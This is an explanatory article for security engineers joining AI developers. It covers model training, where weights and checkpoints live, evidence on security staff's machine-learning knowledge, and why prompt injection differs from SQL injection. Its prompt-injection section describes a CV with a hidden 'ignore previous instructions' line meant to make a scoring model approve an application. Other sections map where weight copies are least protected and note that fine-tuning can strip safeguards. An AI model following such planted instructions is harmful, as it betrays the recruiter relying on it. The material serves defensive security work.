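# The machine learning that experienced security professionals need to learn when they join AI developers

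## How is an AI model made and run?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates, for every fragment of text that might come next, how probable that fragment is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to produce their replies one fragment at a time. The program consists of a surprisingly small amount of code and a very large collection of numbers called weights (or parameters). The developer sets the weights by training, which means running the code over enormous amounts of text and automatically adjusting the weights until the predictions improve.

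Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Much of what that money buys ends up in the model's weights, which are files that people can copy. This is a large part of why AI developers hire people who have spent years protecting networks, accounts and servers. These people know how to protect a valuable file, but they usually haven't seen how weights are made, which affects where the copies are and what an outsider can access.

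### From a prompt to a probability

Before a model processes a prompt such as "The key opened the", software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The four tokens in this prompt might become 12, 845, 3071 and 5. The numbers have no meaning in themselves. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy points out in *microgpt*, a working language model in 200 lines of code that he published in February 2026, that emoji would work just as well.

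The model then uses each token's number to look up one row in a table of weights. That row is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents the token. In the invented model here, each vector has two numbers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a family of six real models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and its developers published nearly everything about how they made it. Its largest model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and vectors of 6,144 numbers.

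The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 61 in that model, with the output of each layer becoming the input of the next. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step mixes some information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for the final "the" then carries some information about keys and opening. The feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplying vectors by grids of weights and adding up the results.

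Suppose that after the last layer the vector at the final position is (2, 1). The model holds one more row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and it multiplies the vector by each row, number by number, and adds. For "door", with weights (1, 1), this gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. That raw score is called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. If only four tokens could follow, the result would be this:

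| Possible next token | Its output weights | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 1.0, 1.0 | 3 | 20.09 | 66% |
| safe | 0.5, 1.0 | 2 | 7.39 | 24% |
| lock | 0.5, 0.0 | 1 | 2.72 | 9% |
| banana | −0.5, 0.0 | −1 | 0.37 | 1% |

The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. It appends the token to the text and goes through the layers again for the next one. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. Running a trained model like this is called inference, and it does not change the weights. A conversation changes a model only if the developer later trains on the transcript.

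### One step of training

Training uses the same calculation, but on text whose continuation is already known. Suppose the training data contains "The key opened the safe". The model gave "safe" a probability of 24.2%. The loss measures how far that prediction fell short of certainty. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, here −ln(0.242) = 1.42. The loss would be 0 if the model had been certain of "safe", and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

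The first of the two output weights for "safe" is 0.5. The gradient of the loss for this weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. For an output weight of the correct token, the gradient is the token's probability minus 1, times the number that the weight multiplies. Here that is (0.242 − 1) × 2 = −1.52. The gradient is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. The simplest training rule multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.652. When the model runs on the same prompt again with everything else unchanged, the logit for "safe" is 2.30, its probability is 30%, and the loss falls to 1.20.

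For weights deeper in the stack, the software starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, multiplying rates of change as it goes. One backward pass yields a gradient for every weight in the model. Karpathy's program updates its 4,192 weights 1,000 times. The K2 developers followed the same steps on a larger scale. They updated the roughly 379 billion weights of their largest model 450,000 times in the main stage of training alone, averaging each gradient over about 33.5 million tokens.

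Few developers use the simplest rule. For years the standard has been the method in *Adam* (2014), which keeps two extra numbers for each weight: a running average of its recent gradients and a running average of their squares. In Karpathy's settings, the first average becomes 0.85 times its old value plus 0.15 times the new gradient, and the second becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the new gradient squared. Both averages are then corrected for having started at zero, and the weight moves by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight therefore moves steadily when its gradients keep the same sign and hardly moves when they keep changing sign. On the first step, that division gives 1 or −1, so the weight in the example would move by exactly 0.1, to 0.6, however large the gradient.

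These remembered numbers are the optimizer state. Training uses them to keep track of which way each weight was heading, but inference doesn't need them. The developers of K2 stopped training partway, threw the optimizer state away, and continued from the weights with somewhat different data, raising the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, against 0.88 before the break, though the new data accounts for an unknown part of that difference. Training then went on for another 240,000 steps. So somebody who obtains the weights without the optimizer state can still train the model further, after a rough start.

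The size of the optimizer state also depends on the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained with a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights and a variant of Adam for the rest. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the same company avoided Adam for some very large tables of weights to save memory, and chose a method that, like Muon, stores one number per weight instead of two.

### The stages, from raw text to a running service

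Developers repeat the training step through several stages, which differ mainly in the data and in what counts as a good output.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Web pages, code, scientific papers, text that other models wrote | A filtered collection of tokens without duplicates |
| Pretraining | Random weights and trillions of tokens | A base model, which continues any text |
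| Fine-tuning | A base model and a smaller, chosen set of examples | A model that answers requests in the intended manner |
| Reinforcement learning | A model, a set of tasks and a way to score attempts | New weights that score better on such tasks |
| Evaluation | A set of weights and a set of tests | Scores, and a decision to go back or go on |
| Deployment | The final weights, serving software, filters | A service that people can use, or files that they can download |

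Pretraining accounts for most of the computing. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 1.9 trillion in a stage its developers call mid-training, which is also next-token prediction but uses better-chosen data and much longer documents. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. It may well continue a question with more questions, because text on the web often follows one question with another.

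Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. The most common kind, supervised fine-tuning, uses example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model, describes the main technical change: the developers compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model gets better at writing replies and not at predicting what users type.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of imitating text. It might try to fix a program in a sandbox or find a fact with a search engine. Other software scores the result, and the model's weights are updated to make successful attempts more likely. The model therefore has to run during training. For *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's developers spread this work over 72 servers and kept two sets of weights, one in the training software and one in the software that generated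 the attempts. At the start of every step, the system gathered the updated weights, converted them to the second program's format and wrote them to shared memory for that program to load. Security engineers should therefore expect the weights to be changed and copied repeatedly before release, at this stage in particular.

The order of the stages varies between developers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, and Instella-MoE's developers released a saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) from each stage. The K2 developers put reinforcement learning before fine-tuning for their largest model. They used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. They then merged the copies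 into one model by arithmetic on their weights, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned it on about 330 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together took 13.3 days.

Evaluation belongs at every stage of this sequence, including the end. It is also the weakest part of the process for anyone who wants assurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in the real world. The developer finally deploys a system that includes more than the model. The report gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access, and filters on inputs and outputs.

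### Why a large model needs many GPUs

Nearly all of this arithmetic happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Each GPU has its own fast memory, which isn't large compared with a model. The K2 developers used servers with eight GPUs, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. The weights of their largest model take up 758 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing them takes six of the eight GPUs, and inference needs more memory for intermediate results.

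Training needs far more memory. *ZeRO* (2019), the paper behind much of today's practice of splitting models across GPUs, counts 16 bytes per weight for training with the Adam optimizer: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and four for each of the two running averages Adam keeps. A model with 7.5 billion weights therefore needs 120 gigabytes before it processes any text. At the same rate, the largest K2 model would need about 6 terabytes, the whole memory of more than forty GPUs. Developers use many more chips than that to finish training sooner. Pretraining a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

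Developers split a model across GPUs in more than one way. In the K2 runs for the largest model, the eight GPUs in a server each held a slice of every large grid of weights. The developers then spread these slices, with their gradients and optimizer state, over all the servers in the run, so each GPU stored only a small share. Before computing a layer, the GPUs collected the missing pieces from one another, and they discarded them afterwards. The weights therefore cross the cluster's internal network continuously throughout training.

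Wherever a model is serving users, there is in practice a complete copy of its weights in GPU memory, in a form the chips can compute with. Encrypting the files on disk doesn't protect that copy. Keeping the weights somewhere safer and fetching them when needed works only up to a point. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes software that keeps parts of a model in a server's ordinary memory or on disk, but a GPU can compute only with weights it has loaded, and each new token needs another pass through all the layers. A K2 server could take in at most 400 gigabytes a second over its network connections, so bringing in the full weights would take about two seconds, and doing that for every token of a reply would make the model useless as a product. Like many recent models, this one uses only about 23 billion of its weights for any given token, but that doesn't help much, because the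 selection changes from token to token and all the weights have to be ready.

### How this differs from ordinary software

Reviewers can learn what ordinary software does by reading its code, because programmers wrote the behaviour there. A model's code reveals very little about its behaviour, which depends on the data it was trained on. Karpathy's program makes up plausible first names, such as "kamon" and "vialan", because he trained it on 32,000 real ones. Apart from the few lines that download those names, the code for the model and its training loop would work just as well on other short texts, and would then produce something else. Reviewing the code is still worth doing for all the usual reasons.

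Reading the weights doesn't show what a model will do either. *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a class exercise based on Karpathy's program, provides its model's 4,192 weights in one small file. Anyone who opens it can see every number in the model and still not know which names it will produce. In the worked example above, the meaning of one output weight was clear only because the model was tiny and made up for the example. Researchers study the insides of trained models and have had partial results, but they can't yet read a model from top to bottom and know what it does, as they could with a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the inner workings of models poorly understood.

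A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can often locate the faulty line, change it, and show that the fault is gone. The K2 developers had no such line to change when they noticed that long training on complicated tasks left their small models prone to getting stuck in repetitive loops. They collected examples of the looping, paired them with better continuations, and trained the models further. This kind of remedy makes a fault rarer, but it may also change other behaviour, because the update alters weights that serve many purposes. Developers can instead leave the model alone and add a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs. The filter is ordinary software and can be patched, but the model behind it still has the fault.

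Some evidence suggests that this kind of retraining often hides a behaviour instead of removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper", which a little more fine-tuning can remove. An update on safeguards to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that fewer than 100 training examples have been enough to undo techniques meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. Removing harmful material from the training data seems to hold up better. The report's 2026 edition says this is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it can also remove useful abilities. It has to be done before pretraining, the most expensive stage, so it can't be used to fix a model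 that already exists.

### Using a model and having it

Most customers of AI companies never receive the weights. They use a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The customer's text goes to the company's servers, which run inference and send back text, sometimes with a few of the probabilities. The company can log and filter requests, close an account, or replace the model overnight for everybody. Customers can keep the answers, and some use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

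Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model unobserved, without the company's servers. They can also fine-tune it for any purpose, remove its safeguards and make more copies. Some developers release their models' weights deliberately, and these models are called open-weight. Hugging Face or another site that hosts the files can take them down, but copies already downloaded remain, and nobody can make their owners install a corrected version.

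As a middle option, a company can let customers fine-tune a model through its API. The customer can then change how the model behaves without holding the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such models as closed and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

A thief who copied a closed model's weights could use them as freely as someone who had downloaded an open model, and would have no legal or commercial reason to use them responsibly. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind up to December 2025. The hardware needed to run a stolen model would be a modest obstacle. The largest K2 model runs on a single server, and the smallest, at 2.2 gigabytes, is meant for phones.

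## What do experienced security staff already know, and what do they lack?

The weights of a closed model sit on servers that employees reach through accounts and networks, and experienced security engineers know a lot about all three. What they don't know about machine learning is harder to establish. Studies suggest that a gap exists, but they are small and mostly took place outside the companies that build leading models. Job advertisements give some evidence of the gap's size, which seems to depend a good deal on the role.

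### Interviews and surveys

The best-known evidence, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), predates ChatGPT. Microsoft staff interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations, though at some smaller ones this was the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were cybersecurity firms, so the group should have been well informed. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that target a model or its training data. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was mainly worried about targeted phishing and malware and said that attacks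 on models looked "futuristic", which was probably a fair ranking in 2020.

Many security analysts wrongly expected the algorithms in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, the standard libraries for building models, to be secure already against attacks on models, apparently because large companies published them. That assumption is sensible for ordinary software, but even a bug-free copy of PyTorch will train a model on poisoned data just as well as on clean data.

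The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, meaning tampering with the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Nobody chose attacks through the machine learning supply chain or through software dependencies, although these are the routes closest to what security staff already deal with. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so they contain at least one error.)

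Siva Kumar and colleagues left out startups, and most of the organisations they studied were in the United States or Europe. Only two had built their systems without an existing toolkit or service, so the sample is weak evidence about a company that trains its own leading model. Some of the gaps have narrowed since the study. The interviewers wanted a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, like the one the MITRE corporation keeps for ordinary attacks. In the literature review *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) mentions guidance from both MITRE and the US standards institute NIST, but adds that using it takes a level of training that is often missing.

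A newer study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), provides weak evidence. It surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning, recruited through a 2023 conference and a university alumni board. Five of them had encountered a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. The study concludes that people with a security background are more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but this doesn't follow from its data. The question it cites is whether machine learning is "essential", while its table of answers is about how relevant security is to machine learning. In that table, one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one.

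The statistics have problems too. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least as unlikely as the observed one. They report 0.035, but that is the probability of the observed table alone. Adding the other tables that are equally or less likely gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For privacy education they report 0.001, but their printed formula gives 0.18. Even with correct calculations, a sample of twelve people could hardly have settled the question.

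In the second part of the study, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles that reveal a secret string when solved. Ten specialised in information security and two in artificial intelligence. The easier puzzle used a small program that sorted sentences into product categories and learned from whatever the player typed. The player had to feed it sentences until its confidence passed 80% on six test cases, and 12 students solved it. In the harder puzzle, the player had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot until it mistook a particular cookie for another product. Nobody solved it in the 15 minutes allowed.

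This is the closest these studies come to directly testing what security people can do against a system that learns. The test had no comparison group of machine learning students, so the puzzle may have been too hard for anyone to solve in 15 minutes. The participants were also students, without years of professional experience to apply.

Most other studies cover people who know machine learning but not security, the reverse of the newcomers here. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed machine learning practitioners. Boenisch and colleagues, cited by Appel, found that 24% of the practitioners they studied had heard of none of the common attacks they listed. None of these studies tested experienced security staff at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models.

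*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts, some of them from frontier AI developers. It says that established cybersecurity practices alone can't fully deal with the threats to frontier systems. The project ranked most cost-effective was a shared collection of tools, guidance and teaching materials, so these experts seem to think that knowledge is in short supply. But many of the other priorities, such as sharing incident reports and writing playbooks for responding to attacks, would be familiar to anyone in security. Four of the paper's authors disclose that they work at two companies that could profit from its recommendations. The paper also reports opinions about what the field should do and doesn't measure what its staff know.

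### What two developers ask for when they hire

Job advertisements are better evidence about frontier developers, though they show only what a company hopes to find in applicants. The advertisements used here come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so other developers may differ. Neither company is very strict about requirements. Their main lists usually begin with words like "you may be a good fit if" and are followed by optional extras.

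Infrastructure roles require the least machine learning. The duties of OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* include protecting GPU clusters, controlling access to model weights and encrypting checkpoints, but the desired skills are in cloud platforms, data centres and containers, with no mention of machine learning. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Operating Systems* requires at least five years of operating system security or kernel development and doesn't list machine learning even as an optional qualification. The person hired still has to balance security against the needs of researchers training models. For instance, to encrypt checkpoints without slowing a training run, an engineer has to find out how often the run writes them and which programs read them.

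In product security, some knowledge of attacks on models becomes a plus. Anthropic's *Application Security Engineer* reviews designs, runs the programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and helps other engineers write secure code. Familiarity with prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction is optional. (Prompt injection means planting text that a model will follow as if it were an instruction. Model extraction means recovering weights, or facts about a model's structure, from its answers.)

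The red-team role is more demanding. Red teams attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses before others do. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* would attack agents, models that can take actions such as running code. The main list of qualifications includes seven years of conventional security testing and experience with prompt injection and unsafe tool use. A background in AI or data science is only a bonus, so applicants needn't have trained a model.

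Detection staff look for signs of an intruder or a dishonest employee. OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* should have ten years in cybersecurity, and the work includes detection for agents that operate across the company's infrastructure. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response* handles familiar problems such as stolen intellectual property as well as new risks in AI infrastructure. People in these jobs need to know what normal activity looks like. A program that reads all of a model's weights and sends them to dozens of servers would look like theft at most companies, but it may be routine during reinforcement learning. This is a good example of why machine learning environments can be "illegible" to security analysts, as Siva Kumar and colleagues described them in 2020.

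Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* runs security experiments lasting about six months and works inside the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to find out where strict controls break their work. Although the engineer works so closely with these teams, the job advertisement lists experience with training pipelines and inference only among the things strong candidates "may also have", and only enough of it for "grounded conversations with researchers" about what their work needs. By contrast, Anthropic's *Research Engineer* on cybersecurity, who helps train models to write secure code and repair vulnerabilities, should already have experience with machine learning.

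These omissions may mean that the companies think security staff don't need the knowledge, that they can learn it on the job, or that too few applicants have it. The advertisement for the Security Labs job best fits learning on the job, since the work plainly uses the knowledge.

### Which habits carry over

Appel finds that machine learning security has largely the same goals as ordinary IT security but uses very different measures. According to research in the same review, people who don't distinguish between the two may overrate established defences. The risk of this mistake is therefore greatest where a familiar practice still partly works.

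| Familiar practice | What carries over | What misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Staff can't protect weights that nobody has listed. | A model is not one file. Training produces checkpoints, developers copy weights between programs, and a running service holds them in GPU memory. |
| Dependency review | Software packages need known versions and trusted publishers. | Downloaded models and datasets are dependencies too, and reading a model's weights doesn't tell a reviewer how it will behave. |
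| File scanning | Scanners can catch known malware in model files. | Some model files run code when a program loads them, and scanners can miss it. A file with no code at all can still contain a model with a harmful behaviour. |
| Rate limiting | Limits slow an attacker down and raise the cost. | Someone copying a model's abilities can send ordinary-looking questions from many accounts. |
| Input validation | Checks on file types, lengths and structured fields still help. | No check can reliably separate harmless text from text that will redirect a model. |
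| Patching | Serving software, libraries and filters need updates as usual. | A model has no faulty line to replace. Retraining may only make a fault rarer, and nobody can force a fix onto copies that others have downloaded. |

Input validation deserves a closer look, because here the familiar idea suggests a complete fix that doesn't exist.

### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command:

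`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ann'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name turns the command into this:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every customer. This attack is called SQL injection. A website could reject any name that contains a quotation mark, but that would also reject real names such as O'Neill. The proper remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes `WHERE name = ?` and passes the name to the database separately, as a value. The database fixes the structure of the command without using the value, so nothing the visitor types can change it. It searches for a customer whose name is exactly what the visitor typed and finds none.

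Suppose a recruiter's software gives a language model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV itself. A candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The software joins the instruction and the CV into a single list of tokens, and any part of that list can raise or lower the probability of the next token, wherever the text came from.

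Developers put marker tokens around the different parts of a prompt, and they can stop outsiders from inserting those tokens. But the model has only learned from examples to treat marked text differently. Nothing in its calculation forces it to, whereas a database has to treat a parameter as a value.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C argues that the two problems differ in important ways. He is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority. He writes that many security professionals with experience of web applications assume the two are conceptually similar. His observation comes from conversations, not a survey, but it is about experienced security staff and identifies a specific mistake. The mistake is understandable, because the NCSC itself had suggested two years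 earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

Someone who makes this mistake is likely to look for a filter. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A filter that catches "ignore previous instructions" would miss "the hiring panel has already approved this candidate", which isn't an instruction. Better filters help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

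David C recommends thinking of the model as a confusable deputy instead. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable, so designers should limit what a confused model can do. He likes the rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An email assistant would lose access to private files while it reads a stranger's message. He also suggests logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since failed calls may come from an attacker still refining the attack.

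The rule about privileges doesn't prevent all harm. The model scoring CVs may have no tools to take away, and a false score does damage by itself. A recruiter would have to treat the score as a hint and let a person decide. David C says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

It is uncertain whether the problem is permanent. He mostly writes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, though in one passage he says the risk can't be mitigated. The argument from tokens is strong for current models, but it doesn't rule out a future model with an enforced boundary. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* agrees that filters fall short but is more hopeful about research on separating instructions from data, alongside work on containing the damage.

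Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) calls the NCSC's warning disheartening and relays David C's advice to put resources into reducing the impact. Following that advice requires little that is new to security staff, since restricting privileges and keeping logs are old practices. Web security specialists lacked one fact about how models read text, and once they learn it, much of what they already know becomes useful again.

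### Is the missing knowledge a thin layer?

The gap between what experienced security staff know and what they need to know is arguably small. A thief who wants a model's weights usually needs an account with access or a flaw in a server, and security staff have dealt with both for decades. Two of the professionals whom Kakkad and colleagues surveyed thought companies could avoid attacks on machine learning by following basic security hygiene. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more reason than most to worry about their weights, advertise infrastructure jobs that don't require any machine learning.

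The opposing view is that staff without this knowledge protect the wrong things. They might encrypt every stored checkpoint and believe the weights are safe, while a usable copy remains in GPU memory. They might review a training library's code carefully but let in a dataset that nobody has checked. They can also be too strict. Requiring a manager's approval for every transfer of weights would have immediately stopped training in the reinforcement learning setup that Nvidia used for Llama-Nemotron, where updated weights moved between programs at every step.

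Some of what security staff need to know, such as which controls AI researchers can work under, isn't in any textbook. Anthropic wants its Security Labs engineers to build a mock research environment under extreme isolation and measure how much productivity falls. They would also test arrangements in which even the company's own researchers never have direct access to the raw weights. Anthropic has plenty of machine learning experts and still needs experiments to answer these questions, so a newcomer can't be expected to know the answers in advance, even after a course in machine learning.

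Experienced security staff seem to have only a little machine learning to learn, at least outside red-teaming, but they still need it because a single missing fact can make an expensive control useless. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens at AI developers, so the evidence that the gap is dangerous comes from examples like these and from reports by people in the field. In several of the examples, the missing fact is where the weights are at a given moment and what is copying them.

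## Where do weights and checkpoints exist between training and retirement?

A company that trains a large model soon has many copies of it, in several sizes and at different stages of training. Software makes most of them without anyone approving each one. Some last an hour and others last for years, so a security team protecting the weights has to know which copies currently exist and what they are for.

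A hypothetical model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per weight, a common precision for running a model. A checkpoint from which training can resume can take up 4.8 terabytes (TB), or 12 bytes per weight. Training with Adam needs 16 bytes per weight, but the checkpoint can leave out two for the gradient, which training recalculates, and two for the weight itself, which software can recreate by rounding the four-byte copy. Quantizing the model to 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight shrinks it to 200 GB but loses some accuracy.

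| State | What it contains | Who or what needs it | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Weights and optimizer state, 4.8 TB in many files | Software that restarts training, a few engineers | An unfinished base model of 800 GB. The rest only helps with further training. |
| Branch for fine-tuning or an experiment | A changed copy of 800 GB, or a file of corrections of perhaps 2 GB | Researchers and the jobs they start | A working model, perhaps one that refuses nothing. The corrections alone are useless. |
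| Reinforcement learning | One copy in training, others on the machines that generate attempts, and updates on their way between them | Training and inference software | A nearly finished model that the public may not know about |
| Evaluation copy | Candidate weights, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Testers and automated tests | A model that may refuse less than the released one |
| Quantized or packaged release | 200 GB at 4 bits, with a tokenizer and settings | Engineers who prepare the service, or the public if the weights are open | The whole model in its most portable form |
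| Serving fleet | A complete copy in the memory of every group of GPUs that runs the model | Inference software | The released model without its filters, logs or account bans |
| Cloud partner | The same files on another company's machines | The partner's systems and some of its staff | The same model, through a company whose security the developer doesn't run |
| Archive | Final weights, selected checkpoints, backups | Researchers comparing models, engineers restoring one | An older model, from a place that few people watch |
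| After deletion | Nothing, if the deletion reached every copy | Nobody | Whatever is left on old disks and backups |

### Why training leaves so many checkpoints

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which it released in 2024, on up to 16,000 GPUs. The GPUs ran in sync, so the failure of a single one could stop the whole job. Over a 54-day period, training stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and it attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

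After each failure, training goes back to the latest checkpoint and repeats whatever came after it. Meta must have saved checkpoints more than once an hour, because it achieved more than 90% useful training time. With hourly saves, it would have lost half an hour of work on average at each of the 419 unexpected stops, or about 210 hours in total, which is 16% of the period.

Saving the invented model every hour for 50 days produces 1,200 checkpoints. At 4.8 TB each, keeping them all would take about 5.8 petabytes (5,800 TB). That would fit easily in the storage system Meta used for this training, which held 240 petabytes. A company with that much room may never be forced to delete anything, so it needs a rule for which checkpoints to keep. If it kept the last 24 hourly checkpoints and one from each day, it would have about 350 TB at the end, and could still go back several weeks if training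 had gone wrong unnoticed.

Meta's engineers had to make significant interventions only three times in those 54 days, and automation handled the other stops. The software that restarts training therefore needs standing permission to read checkpoints. Security staff can limit that software's account to one storage location and one training cluster, and set an alert for any use of the account outside them.

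They also need to know what a checkpoint looks like on disk. At Meta, each GPU saved its own part, of between 1 megabyte and 4 GB. An alert that looks for one enormous file would miss all of them. A thief needs nearly all the parts but only a fraction of their contents. Dropping the optimizer state and rounding the four-byte weights to two reduces 4.8 TB to 800 GB. (Some checkpoint formats can also run an attacker's code when a program loads them.)

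### Branches and unfinished models

Developers often run several experiments between pretraining and release. A team with new training examples copies the base model, trains the copy on them and compares the results. Ten such experiments leave 8 TB of working models, probably in individual researchers' folders.

Teams can save space by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of corrections to them. In a widely used method called low-rank adaptation, the correction to each large grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. A 16,384 by 16,384 grid contains about 268 million weights. Its two thin grids might be 16,384 by 16 and 16 by 16,384, with about 524,000 numbers in total. At that ratio, corrections for the whole invented model take up about 1.6 GB.

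Somebody who stole only this file couldn't run it, because the corrections have to be added to the right base weights. But if the company started from an open-weight model, anyone can download the 800 GB of base weights, and the small file contains everything that was secret. Staff can't tell how sensitive a fine-tuning file is without knowing which model it belongs to.

An unreleased copy of a model can be more worth stealing than the released one. A base model fresh from pretraining usually hasn't learned to refuse requests, but differences in ability may matter more, since a little fine-tuning can undo some safeguards in finished models too. In the months before a launch, a company's most capable model may be an unreleased checkpoint on a research cluster, while its strictest controls protect the public service.

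### Reinforcement learning keeps the weights moving

*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers often split reinforcement learning between two clusters. Generating attempts takes more than 70% of the time and suits different hardware from training. The generating cluster may be in another data centre, and it needs the updated weights before every batch. Sending all the weights of a trillion-weight model between two Amazon cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes. Sending a 247 GB checkpoint takes 750 seconds, and at that speed the invented model would need about 40 minutes per update.

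Almost all of this traffic repeats values the inference machines already have. The usual two-byte format can represent 0.5039 and 0.5078 but nothing in between. With a learning rate of one millionth, one step rarely moves a weight far enough to reach the next value. The training software keeps a four-byte copy of the weights, where these small movements accumulate until they are large enough to register. Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the values changed per step in six open-weight models. Their system sends only the changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes another such system, which sends each inference machine 140 MB instead of 14 GB.

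These small updates are useless to somebody without the version they apply to, but a thief who already had an earlier copy could use them to keep it current. In that respect they are as sensitive as full checkpoints. If 1% of the invented model's weights change in a step, the new values take up about 8 GB before compression, not counting their positions. A rule that protects only files above a certain size could easily miss them.

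The choice of training software also affects how many copies of the weights exist. To find which weights have changed, the software usually compares them with a complete copy of the old ones. In the system that Jiang and colleagues built, this copy is spread across the ordinary memory of the training servers. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) presents a design that doesn't need this copy. Either system can send updates through shared storage, where they may remain until somebody deletes them. An engineer might choose between such systems for speed alone and not tell the security team that one of them keeps another full copy of the model.

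### From testing to service

Some evaluations need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, because someone checking whether it could help build a weapon learns little if it refuses every question. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) allows such versions to be shared with trusted users if vetting, monitoring and other controls provide equivalent assurance. Developers sometimes create these versions by training a separate set of weights, which is another copy to protect. In other cases, they only turn off a filter for one customer and leave the weights unchanged.

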